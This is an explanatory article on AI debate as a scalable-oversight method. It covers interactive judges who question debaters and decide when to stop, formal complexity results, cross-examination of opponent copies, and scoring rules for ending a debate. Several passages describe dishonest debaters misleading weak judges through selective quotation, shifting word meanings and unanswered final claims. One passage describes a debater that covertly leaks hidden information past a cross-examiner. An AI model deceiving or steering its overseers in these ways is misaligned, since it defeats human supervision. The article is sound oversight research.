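# Interactive judges in AI debate: questioning the debaters and deciding when to stop

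## What an interactive judge can do

In AI debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks an answer. The debaters are usually language models, though people have filled the role in several experiments. In some versions, the judge reads the finished transcript and then decides. In others, the judge can question the debaters, tell them what to argue about next, or end the debate once the case seems clear. Neither approach is obviously better, because an interactive judge can draw out information that neither debater volunteered but can also ask about the wrong thing or stop too soon.

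Debate is meant to help people supervise models that know more than they do. Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their output, which works as long as the human can tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true. A grader who knows much less than the model may face two well-written answers that only the models can check. Researchers call the search for a solution scalable oversight. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two equally capable systems argue against each other and rewarding the winner, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal relies on the empirical assumption that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

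### Debate and consultancy

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most later experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that the experimenter can count how often the judge picks the correct answer. The debater assigned the correct answer is called the honest side and the other the dishonest side, regardless of their motives. A round consists of one turn by each debater.

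Testing whether the opponent matters requires a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, use consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge hears no one else. The consultant gets twice a debater's allowance of text, so that a round of consultancy can contain as much argument as a round of debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a system has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also study a milder variant, open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would give.

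The judge's questions matter more in consultancy than in debate, because a consultant has no opponent to point out a missing quotation. The judge has to suspect that one is missing and ask for it.

In static judging, the judge reads a finished transcript and rules without having spoken to the debaters. In interactive judging, the judge can speak during the debate, end it, or both. A static judge's transcript can still contain questions, provided the judge did not ask them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a "static" consultancy in which GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, questioned the consultant, and a human later read the transcript and ruled on it.

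### The hidden-passage task

Testing any of this requires a judge who cannot check the answer and an experimenter who can. In 2018 few AI systems were better than people at anything that could be debated in words, so Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who knew more than the judge instead of debaters who reasoned better. In their small experiment, the debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels that the debaters revealed.

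The hidden-passage task does the same with a story. Its questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built to test models on long texts. The dataset has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts, averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) per text. Debate researchers mostly use the fiction, which comes from the free online library Project Gutenberg and is largely science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s.

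Much of the appeal of Pang and colleagues' questions comes from how they were made. Hired writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, read each text and wrote questions with four options. For each question, five other people then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. A separate group read the whole text without a time limit, answered each question, said whether it had a single best answer, and named the most tempting wrong option. Questions that most of the hurried readers missed form the HARD subset, about half of the total.

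For debate, experimenters cut the four options to two, the correct answer and a wrong one. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues keep the wrong answer that careful readers found most tempting, while Kenton and colleagues generally pick a wrong answer at random. Both debaters can read the whole story. The judge sees the question, the two answers, and whatever the debaters quote.

Debaters can quote only a small part of the story in each round. Michael and colleagues give each debater 750 characters a turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation. Their stories average 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together can quote about 1.8% of the text in a round. Khan and colleagues allow each debater up to 150 words a round. In both designs, software marks quotations that match the story word for word, and Khan and colleagues instruct the judge to trust only marked quotations.

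Several features make this a good test bed. The stories are invented, so general knowledge is little help. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's starting credence (the probability a judge assigns to an answer) lay between 45% and 55%. The questions come with an answer key. One quotation is seldom enough to answer a question, because the same researchers dropped questions that careful readers had marked as needing only a sentence or two of context. Quotations also tie the debate to the story's text. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell.

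The task is also useful for studying questions because a good question can bring out relevant text that the judge has not seen. The quotation check confirms only that the quoted words are in the story, so a debater can still select unfairly, and a genuine line can mislead badly when the next line is left out. Both debaters can find the missing line, but the judge does not know about it.

That is also the main limit on what the task can show. Its judge lacks information but doesn't necessarily lack ability. When the judge can see the whole problem, as in mathematics or programming, there is no hidden text for a question to uncover. A question can at most get a debater to explain a step or point to a flaw. Kenton and colleagues use tasks of both kinds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses only programming problems and abstract grid puzzles,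 and its judge sees both the whole problem and a proposed solution. A finding about questions in one setting may well not carry over to the other.

### Asking, directing and ending

The word "interactive" covers three powers: asking the debaters questions, choosing which point or side to hear next, and ending the debate. Each changes what the judge learns in a different way, as an invented example can show.

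Suppose the hidden story is about Orrin, who runs a mining station on a small moon and abandons it one morning. The honest debater says he left because he expects the air plant to fail, and the dishonest debater says his employer recalled him. In the first round, the dishonest debater quotes a real line from the story, in which a message from the company lies open on Orrin's desk. The honest debater quotes another, in which Orrin lies awake listening to the pumps. A judge who has read only these two lines might lean towards the dishonest debater's answer, because an order sounds like a reason to leave.

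If the judge stays silent, the debaters decide what to address next. The honest side may quote the message in full, but it may instead spend its second turn on the pumps, and then the judge rules without learning what the message contained.

Suppose the judge can now ask the dishonest side to quote the message, which in the story orders Orrin to stay until a relief ship arrives. The dishonest side cannot quote that and hope to win, so it writes that the timing of the message matters more than the wording. The judge learns a little from this evasion, but far more if the honest side has also seen the question, because the honest side then knows what the judge is missing and can supply the order itself. A private question would have produced only the evasion. Who sees the question therefore matters nearly as much as whether the judge may ask one. Openness also has a drawback, since the dishonest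 side learns what is troubling the judge and can exploit that doubt.

A judge can direct the debate by choosing what the debaters address next. For example, the judge might tell both sides to leave the pumps alone and spend the next round on the message, or ask for one side's reply before the other adds anything new. Both speeches then address the same point, which makes them easier to check against each other. The drawback is that the round leaves out whatever the judge didn't choose. If the judge had picked Orrin's quarrel with his engineer, which neither answer depends on, the round would have ended with the message still unread.

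Ending the debate fixes the transcript on which the judge rules. A judge who stops after the first round, persuaded by the message on the desk, picks the wrong answer even though the quotation is accurate. If the judge instead stops once the order to stay has come out, the transcript contains the evidence needed to decide the case, and there is no further round in which the dishonest debater might revive the doubt.

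Irving and colleagues considered letting the judge end the debate but decided against it: "We do not stop when the human thinks they can correctly judge". Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali seems clearly better. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska seem clearly better, until the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge could have felt sure at each stage and been wrong at some of them. Their debate instead continues until a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, or until it reaches a limit on statements.

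Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when the debate ends, which the original proposal did not allow. If the debate can always go on for another round, a debater can never count on a lie being the last word, so it always has an incentive not to lie. The judge also receives a small penalty for each extra round, which discourages endless debates. This argument is compatible with the original proposal's, which concerns a judge who feels sure too early. A rule that let the judge prolong a debate but not cut it short would partly address both concerns.

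### How the main designs divide these powers

The judge has the most to do in the design of Michael and colleagues. The judge writes before any argument and again after every round, using up to 750 characters to ask questions, interpret the debate so far, or demand that one side prove a particular point. Each turn also includes the judge's current credence, which both debaters see, so even a judge who asks nothing gives them information. A debater whose side is at 20% knows that it has to try something else. Taking part live could also leak information to the judge, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the software held back each round's speeches until both were in.

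In the interactive debates of Khan and colleagues, the judge can address a statement to either debater after each round. There are always three rounds, so the judge can make two statements before ruling. In both designs, the judge can make requests of the debaters but can't enforce them. The rules set the speaking order, and the only risk in ignoring a request is that the judge will be displeased at the end of the debate.

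*Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate trials at OpenAI, describes rules under which the debaters do the questioning and the judge stays silent until the end. Earlier trials in the project had let judges interact with the debaters. Under the later rules, each side makes a few short claims and objects to the other's. The dishonest side then picks one disputed objection as the subject of the next round, and this repeats until the dispute is narrow enough to judge. The researchers chose that rule to be conservative, since a procedure that works under it does not depend on a lucky choice of topic. A debater may also cross-examine a copy of the opponent, frozen at the moment it made an earlier statement. The judge does not see this exchange, but the debater can later show the judge the answer.

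Elasky and colleagues use a loose form of debate. A proposer writes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it, so the two may end up on the same side.

| Design | May the judge speak? | Who sees the judge's question? | Who or what ends the debate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | No | No judge question | A limit on statements, or a debater who resigns |
| Barnes and colleagues, later rules | No | No judge question; debaters question copies of each other and may show the judge the answers | A depth limit, or debaters who leave no objection in dispute |
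| Michael and colleagues | Yes, before the first round and after each one | Both debaters | The judge |
| Khan and colleagues, static debate | No | No judge question | Fixed at three rounds |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive debate | Yes, between rounds | Both debaters | Fixed at three rounds |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not in debate; yes in consultancy | The consultant | Fixed, three rounds by default |
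| Elasky and colleagues | No | No judge question | Fixed at two rounds of speeches |

The two most recent designs deliberately leave the judge's questions out of debate. Kenton and colleagues based this choice on what Khan and colleagues had reported about such questions. Elasky and colleagues cite the same work and their own preliminary trial.

The differences between the rows limit what we can learn by comparing them. The two versions that Khan and colleagues ran have the same fixed length and differ in whether the judge may speak, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of speaking. No comparison in the table isolates the effect of letting the judge end the debate, because the only judge who can do so can also ask questions and give directions. In Kenton and colleagues, debate differs from consultancy in two ways, since it adds an opponent and doesn't let the judge speak.

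## What formal models say about questions

A judge's questions could plausibly help a great deal or change nothing. They could help because only the judge knows what is confusing the judge. Both debaters have read the whole story, so they may not notice what an outsider fails to follow unless the judge asks. But questions could also be redundant, because debate is a zero-sum game, in which whatever hurts one side helps the other. If a question would expose a weakness in the dishonest side's case, the honest side already has a reason to point it out. A consultant has no such opponent, so if this argument is right, questions should matter in consultancy and add little to debate.

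Both arguments have premises that can fail. Questions help only if the debaters can't guess the judge's doubt and the judge can put it into words. A judge who misreads a quotation without noticing, for example, won't know to ask about it. Questions are redundant only if the opponent knows the material, foresees how the judge will interpret it, and has room left in its turn to respond. Hidden-passage experiments give both debaters the story, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the opponent can foresee the judge's interpretation.

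In the story of Orrin, the honest debater can easily guess how the judge will interpret the message on the desk, because the dishonest debater has just presented it as a recall. If the honest debater quotes the order to stay until a relief ship arrives, the judge gains nothing by asking a question.

But suppose the judge reads the order and wonders whether the relief ship had already come, in which case Orrin would have been free to go. In the story no ship ever comes. The honest debater has known this since its first reading and doesn't think to mention it, while the dishonest debater may notice the gap and has good reason to keep quiet. The honest debater has the motive that the redundancy argument relies on, but it doesn't know about the judge's doubt, which the judge could resolve by asking one question.

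Under both arguments, nobody in consultancy would produce the order unless the judge asked for it. The arguments differ on how often judges in a debate have doubts that the honest side fails to foresee, and only experiments can measure that.

### What a silent judge can settle

Formal models of debate tend to make the judge's questions redundant, partly because of how they represent the judge. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm that reads the debate question and the transcript and returns a verdict. The debaters have unlimited computing power and know how the algorithm will respond to anything they write, so the judge's questions would reveal no confusion that the debaters could not already predict.

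In these models, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge working alone can settle only the problems in P, the class that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. A single debater who supplies evidence extends the judge's reach to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time given the right evidence. If an opponent may reply, the judge can settle whether some claim survives every possible reply, and each further statement adds another layer of this kind. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, a judge who reads an optimally played debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

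Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left. A range that runs up to 100-digit numbers takes about 330 halvings, although nobody could list all the primes in it. The judge does some addition and subtraction, then tests whether the last number is prime.

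A question from the judge would add nothing to this debate. The obvious one to ask is "which half is wrong?", and Bob already has to answer that unprompted to win.

Debate in this form also can't get beyond PSPACE. An algorithm can work out the best play by trying one continuation, backing up, and trying another, which takes only enough memory to hold a single transcript. As Barnes and colleagues note, the transcript can't be longer than the judge can read, which limits the memory needed.

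### Open questions and private ones

Computer scientists had been studying judges who ask questions for decades before anyone proposed debate for AI. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) describes a judge with little time who questions two lawyers, each of whom knows the whole case. One lawyer wants the judge to learn the facts and the other wants to fool the judge, who can't tell which is which. Later authors call such contests refereed games.

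In the simplest procedure, the lawyers dispute who wins a board game from a given position. The judge asks the lawyer who backs White for a winning move, passes the new position to the lawyer who backs Black, and continues until the game ends or one of them fails to reply. This procedure can decide any problem in PSPACE, as can a debate with a silent judge. The judge's questions only tell each lawyer when to move, which the lawyers could have worked out for themselves.

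Random questions don't help either if everyone can hear everything. The same backtracking search still works, taking the best move for whichever debater is speaking and averaging over the questions the judge might ask. Feige and colleagues prove the stronger result that the judge stays within PSPACE even with secret coin tosses, provided that both debaters' messages are public and the dishonest debater sees each honest message before replying.

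The result changes if the judge questions each debater separately, with neither hearing the other's exchange. Feige and Kilian later proved, as Kol and Raz (2014) recount in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, that over many rounds such a judge can settle exactly the problems in EXP, those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. Complexity theorists generally think EXP is larger than PSPACE. The backtracking search no longer works because a debater must give the same answer in every situation that looks the same to it, even where the other side has heard different questions. An algorithm looking for the best play must therefore consider a debater's whole strategy at once, and that strategy can be exponentially large.

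The gain depends on follow-up questions. If the judge has only one round of private questions, the class is PSPACE again. One round is still powerful compared with an open debate, which needs more statements as the input grows to reach PSPACE.

A judge who listens to a single expert without asking questions can settle problems in NP. A judge who puts random questions to that expert can settle everything in PSPACE, a result from around 1990 that Gutoski (2010) describes in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*. In a debate, by contrast, questions that everyone hears don't extend the range of problems the judge can settle, as the redundancy argument predicts.

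Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both show the judge's questions to both debaters, so their debates correspond to the open case. In a refereed game, hiding the exchange makes it harder for the dishonest side to keep its answers consistent with the rest of its case, and it doesn't hurt the honest side, which already knows what the judge needs to hear. Outside that model, the honest side may need an open question to learn what the judge is missing, as it did with Orrin's message, so the formal result doesn't show that private questions would improve these debates.

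One formal result suggests that secrecy could help weaker judges in an open debate. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) considers a judge whose memory is far too small to hold the transcript, while each debater sees everything the other says. Such a judge can decide only problems in NP if the debaters see its coin tosses, but every problem in PSPACE if the tosses stay hidden. People reading a long debate can't hold all of it in mind either, so they may be closer to this judge than to the one that Irving and colleagues assume.

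None of this transfers very directly to real debates, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". A complexity class groups problems by how their difficulty grows with size, so a question that cut a debate from ten rounds to one would matter enormously to a human judge without changing the class. The theory hardly applies to the hidden-passage task, because a judge could answer the question by reading the story. The experimenter prevents this by limiting quotation, and no theorem here covers such a limit.

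The other difficulty is that the theorem, besides letting the theorist pick a judge to suit the problem, assumes two debaters who never miss a winning reply. The Alignment Forum essay *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* points out that debate can solve only a smaller class of problems if optimal play is not assumed. The theorem therefore excludes the honest debater who forgets to mention the relief ship. The results are a reason to expect open questions to matter less as debaters get better at anticipating the judge, but they don't measure how much a question helps when the debaters are ordinary people or current models.

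### Questioning copies of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues introduced their rule for cross-examining copies after informal debates in which dishonest debaters kept evading direct questions. They aimed it particularly at arguments that depend on a word changing its meaning.

One test question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the ice sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the water spills over.

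That argument uses "the iceberg" in two ways. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase as the air leaves, but the total displacement doesn't, so nothing spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. When the honest debater attacks the spill, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant the whole object, and when the honest debater attacks the increase, the dishonest debater can claim to have meant the ice. Explaining this switch to a judge who is new to the physics takes more than the 250 characters the rules allow for an argument.

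Under the rule, the honest debater picks the suspicious sentence and writes a question of up to 200 characters, such as "Does the displacement include the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice?" The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after it wrote that sentence. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the coming attack. The honest debater may question perhaps ten such copies, which can't communicate with one another, and chooses which answer to show the judge.

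If the copies answer "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from the ice's displacement to the spill. If they answer "the ice and the air", it attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes. If they disagree with one another, it can show the judge the contradiction. If a copy refuses to choose, Barnes and colleagues hope that the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if the refusals continue, show the judge one of them. Handling refusals is the weakest part of the scheme, and they acknowledge that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it. A dishonest debater can also use the rule to question an honest one ten times and show the judge its most careless answer.

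People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggest substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can send the debate back to the earlier round and replay it with that answer fixed. In another, which they had not tested, each debater has a partner outside the room. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed an answer, the opponent's partner answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. The challenger's partner then reads both answers and tries to identify the one written without knowledge of what came later. If the guess is correct, the challenger wins the debate, because this suggests that the opponent changed the answer to suit the argument.

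Barnes and colleagues claim that the rule expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in exponential time, given evidence that may be exponentially long. Their example is a computation that runs for exponentially many steps and whose state is too big to write out in the debate. The dishonest debater describes the state at the start, the middle and the end. If the states were small enough to write out, the honest debater could pick the faulty half and repeat, as with the primes. But each description here is vague enough to fit exponentially many states. Some of these fit what came before and others fit what comes after, so the honest debater can't tell which half to attack.

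The honest debater can get the missing detail by asking a copy of the dishonest debater, taken from the start of the debate, for any single bit of the state at any moment. If the copies mostly agree, the dishonest debater has in effect committed itself to a complete record, though nobody has had to write it down. The honest debater follows that record to a single faulty step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. The judge sees the faulty step if the dishonest debater sticks to the record, and the earlier copies will probably contradict the dishonest debater if it changes one of the bits. Barnes and colleagues work through this case and refer to a separate proof for the full result.

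This claim fits an older one that Gutoski describes. The class of problems a judge can decide by questioning a single side grows from PSPACE to NEXP when that side consists of several experts who can't talk to each other. The added power comes from keeping the experts separate, much as police do with suspects, so a judge doesn't gain it by questioning one debater who remembers the whole debate.

The assumptions are demanding, since each debater must know everything its opponent knows, including how often the opponent's copies would give each answer, and both must be able to reason about exponentially large objects. Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no stable solution, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with others. They were more worried that, once debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can offer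 an argument so long or confusing that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't find the mistake, which leaves nothing specific to ask about.

### A cross-examiner who can stop the debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) proposed doubly-efficient debate, which addresses part of this problem by limiting how much work an honest debater has to do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates one version of it and examines what that version's cross-examiner fails to catch.

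The debaters disagree about the result of a long computation that sometimes consults human judgement. People may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so each step produces a 1 or a 0 with some probability. One debater claims that the computation returns "yes" at least two-thirds of the time, and the other acts as cross-examiner. At every step, the first debater states the probability that the next bit is 1. Independent copies of the two debaters then supply random numbers, which are combined so that neither side controls the result. The combined number is used to turn the stated probability into a bit. The cross-examiner also estimates the probability itself and can stop the debate if the stated figure looks wrong.

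The judge then samples the disputed step. If the figure is too inaccurate, the cross-examiner wins; otherwise the first debater does. If the cross-examiner never objects, the last bit decides the debate. Both debaters can do their part in polynomial time and the judge examines at most one step, which is why the protocol is called "doubly efficient". Instead of asking questions in words, the cross-examiner chooses what the judge looks at and when the debate stops. In some of the interactive designs, the judge makes those choices.

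"Efficient" has its theoretical meaning here. The number of samples the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it does depend on *K*, which measures how strongly small changes in the steps can alter the final result. In Holland and colleagues' version, the judge draws 192*d*² log 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. That is about 20 million samples even for *K* = 1, and if the disputed step is a human judgement, the judge has to ask a person again for each sample.

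Holland and colleagues study a debater that wins honestly while using its freedom to convey something else. In their example, a debater shows that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame, which nobody asked about. In the formal version, the debater shifts every stated probability slightly up or down according to a hidden fact. Holland and colleagues prove that if the shift Δ is smaller than 1/(16*d*), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of what the computation's true probability would give it. They also prove that the information leaked about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until there is nothing left to reveal.

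These quantities matter only in very long debates. With *d* = 150, the shift must stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²*T* doesn't reach 1 until the computation has run nearly six million steps. The proof has little bearing on a three-round debate over a short story, although debaters who quote selectively in such a debate exploit the same weakness.

Their remedy also lets the cross-examiner challenge the average error over the last *W* steps, which exposes a consistent bias even when no single figure is far enough off to dispute. They prove that, when the claim is true, a debater who reports without bias still wins at least three-fifths of the time, while one whose reports are shifted by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins at most once in 150 debates. The window must be longer than 256 steps to catch any shift small enough to fall under their earlier guarantee, and a longer window means more work for the judge.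 A debater can also keep its bias slightly below the new threshold, and in a debate much longer than the window, the resulting errors can still add up.

### A person questioning one model

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person questioning a single model about one fixed claim, as in consultancy. By the redundancy argument, this is the case where questions should be most useful. The paper examines when the model's answers justify accepting the claim, allowing for the person making mistakes.

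In the paper's model, a question counts as evidence only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing the check, however cleverly the AI replies. The paper gives the example of an organiser reviewing a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, draws one at random, and checks the AI's answer against the original records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one is broken, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding the problem.

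The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly. Each pass divides the score by 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to the conversation.

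The guarantee can require many checks. With 20 requirements, a tolerated error of 5% and an organiser who makes no mistakes, it takes 59 passed checks, nearly three times as many as checking every requirement once. Random checking is more efficient when a false claim has to be wrong in many places. If a quarter of the requirements had to fail, 11 checks would be enough. Extra checks also make it more likely that a true claim is rejected. If the model answers each question adequately 99% of the time, the guaranteed chance that a true schedule passes all 59 checks is only about 55%.

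Questions that only ask for clarification use up a round without changing the score. They can still help the person decide where to look next, so Zhang and colleagues mix questions that follow the conversation with random checks. Only the random checks are guaranteed to add evidence. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second model asked the questions, but these had no human participants, so they can't show how reliably people carry out the checks.

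A judge in a hidden-passage consultancy would struggle to meet their standard. In the stories that Michael and colleagues used, a judge who demanded a random extract as long as a debater's quotation allowance for one turn would have roughly a 1 in 111 chance of getting any particular extract. If only one extract exposes the consultant, random requests will almost never find it. Asking for the text of the message on Orrin's desk is far better, but its value depends on the judge suspecting that the message matters, and the model does not bound how often a judge's suspicions are right.

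## When another round is worth its cost

Following up a suspicion takes a round, and the judge can't know beforehand whether the round will repay the time. Michael and colleagues turned this into a calculation by scoring their judges:

score = log₂(credence in the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued the debate)

The 0.05 is the turn penalty. The best possible score is zero, which goes to a judge who is certain, correct and never continues. Without penalties, a judge who ends at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is correct, and a judge who ends at 90% on one answer scores −0.15 if it is right and −3.32 if it is wrong. The judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, so their incentive to score well came from a leaderboard of average scores.

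Without a penalty, a judge could continue the debate until the debaters had quoted the whole story, which would take about 55 rounds at the average story length. The experiment would then no longer test whether debate helps someone who hasn't read the story.

Under the logarithmic score, a judge lowers its expected score by reporting anything other than its true belief. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. For example, if a judge believes an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting 70% gives an expected score of −0.88, while reporting 90% gives −1.10 and reporting 50% gives −1. The penalty doesn't change which report is best, because it subtracts the same amount whatever credence the judge reports. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) state the general result in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

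The judge enters a credence at every turn and then chooses whether to end the debate on it, so honesty is also best at any intermediate turn where the judge might stop. Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge never has a reason to mislead the debaters, which seems slightly too strong. Only the final credence is scored, but the debaters see the earlier ones and react to them. A judge at 80% could announce 50% to make the leading side work harder, then give the true figure at the end without losing any score.

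### The price of a round in bits

Suppose the judge is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 70% credence are correct 70% of the time. If it stops at credence *p*, its expected score, ignoring penalties already incurred, is *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The negative of this score is the binary entropy *H*(*p*), which measures the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits. It equals 1 at 50% and 0 at certainty.

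If the judge instead hears one more round and then stops, it will end at some new credence *p*′ that it can't yet predict. Its expected score is then minus the average of *H*(*p*′), minus 0.05. Continuing for one round therefore pays when

*H*(*p*) − average *H*(*p*′) > 0.05

Another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty. If the judge starts at 50%, a round that is equally likely to move it to about 63% or 37% removes about that much. The table shows how large an equal swing up or down would have to be to offset the penalty from other starting points.

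| Credence now | Uncertainty left, in bits | Equal swing at which one round just pays |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 13 points, to 63% or 37% |
| 70% | 0.881 | 12 points, to 82% or 58% |
| 90% | 0.469 | 7.5 points, to 97.5% or 82.5% |
| 95% | 0.286 | 5 points, to almost 100% or 90% |
| 99.5% | 0.045 | None |

Once the judge is more than about 99.4% confident in an answer, less than 0.05 bits of uncertainty remain, so even a round that settled the question completely would reduce uncertainty too little to be worth running.

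Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 because they reasoned that a judge at 90% would gain from continuing even if its confidence rose by only two points. The arithmetic is right, since entropy is 0.067 bits lower at 92% than at 90%. But a calibrated judge can't expect its credence to rise, because if it expected to be at 92% after the next round, it should be at 92% already. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) builds a test of rationality on this fact. When someone updates correctly, the expected change in credence is zero, but uncertainty falls on average.

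So a chance of rising to 92% has to come with a chance of falling. If the round is equally likely to take the judge to 92% or 88%, it removes only 0.003 bits of uncertainty on average, about a fifteenth of its cost. If it instead takes the judge to 92% 30 times in 31 and to 30% the other time, the average is still 90%, but the round removes 0.051 bits, just enough to justify its cost. For a judge who is already fairly confident, most of the value of another round comes from the small chance that it will overturn the verdict.

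### Reasons to stop too soon

The condition above accounts only for the next round. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on the mathematics of when to stop, explains when that is safe. The judge should continue whenever one more round is worthwhile, because it can always stop afterwards. But stopping when one more round isn't worthwhile may still be a mistake, because two or more rounds together might be. The one-step rule is fully reliable in problems with a limited number of steps where, once the rule's condition for stopping is met, it would stay met whatever happened next.

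Debates can easily violate that requirement, because a claim and its rebuttal often fall in different rounds. In Michael and colleagues' design, the debaters speak in turn after the opening statements, so nobody answers the second speaker's new claims until the following round. A judge at 50% might expect the next round to end on a claim it can't assess, and the reply a round later to take it to 90% for one side or the other. The first round alone would remove no uncertainty at a cost of 0.05, so a judge who looks only one round ahead would stop, even though the two rounds together would remove 0.53 bits at a cost of 0.10.

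Designers of game-playing programs have had the same problem. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) describes search algorithms that stop too early because a single measurement is often worth less than the time it takes, even when several together would be worth it. The upper limit of 99.4% doesn't have this problem. A judge above it can't gain from any number of rounds, because removing all the remaining uncertainty would be worth less than one penalty.

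The score also leaves out some burdens on the judge, such as the effort of reading two more speeches and writing a reply. Michael and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their judges often ended debates too early even though the penalty was small. Suppose a judge would give up 0.1 points to avoid the work of another round. With the penalty included, another round is then worthwhile only if it raises the judge's expected score by more than 0.15 bits. A judge at 50% would need to expect a move to about 72% or 28%, with either equally likely. Above about 97.8%, no round could raise the expected score enough.

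Strict propriety can't fix this, since it guarantees honest reporting but does little to ensure effort. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) analyses a forecaster who must predict how a biased coin will land tomorrow and can flip it today at a fixed cost per flip. The choice of strictly proper rule affects how many times the forecaster flips the coin, and so how precise the forecast is. Scaling up the whole score would help, because the effort of a round would then be small compared with what the judge could gain from it. Lowering the turn penalty would help less, since another round would still take effort even if there were no penalty.

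Overconfidence has a similar effect, because on average it leads people to undervalue further evidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges of human debates were right 88% of the time when they gave an answer at least 95% credence. A judge at 95% thinks 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, but 88% accuracy implies 0.53 bits. Augenblick and Rabin found a related pattern among more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events, whose credences moved about 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty could justify.

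In one of Michael and colleagues' transcripts, a judge underestimated the value of another round. The question was whether a character, Robert, felt any emotion about killing a man or whether cold logic had won him over completely. After one round, the judge put 70% on cold logic and ended the debate, saying "there is likely to be no follow up". Cold logic was the wrong answer. At 70%, the judge still had 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and a second round needed to remove only about a seventeenth of that to be worthwhile. The debaters had written their opening statements without seeing each other's, so neither had yet responded to the other's argument.

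### What an open end does to the debaters

If the debaters know which round is last, one of them can end it with a false claim that goes unanswered. Suppose that in the last of three rounds, the dishonest debater in Orrin's case asserts that the relief ship landed the night before he left. The debater has no quotation to support this, but the honest debater has no turn left to deny it. The judge can discount anything new in a final speech, but then the honest debater's late evidence loses weight too.

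When the judge can prolong the debate, no debater is guaranteed the last word. Michael and colleagues suggest this is one reason their debates helped judges when earlier one- and two-turn debates had not. Those earlier debates also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of letting the judge prolong the debate.

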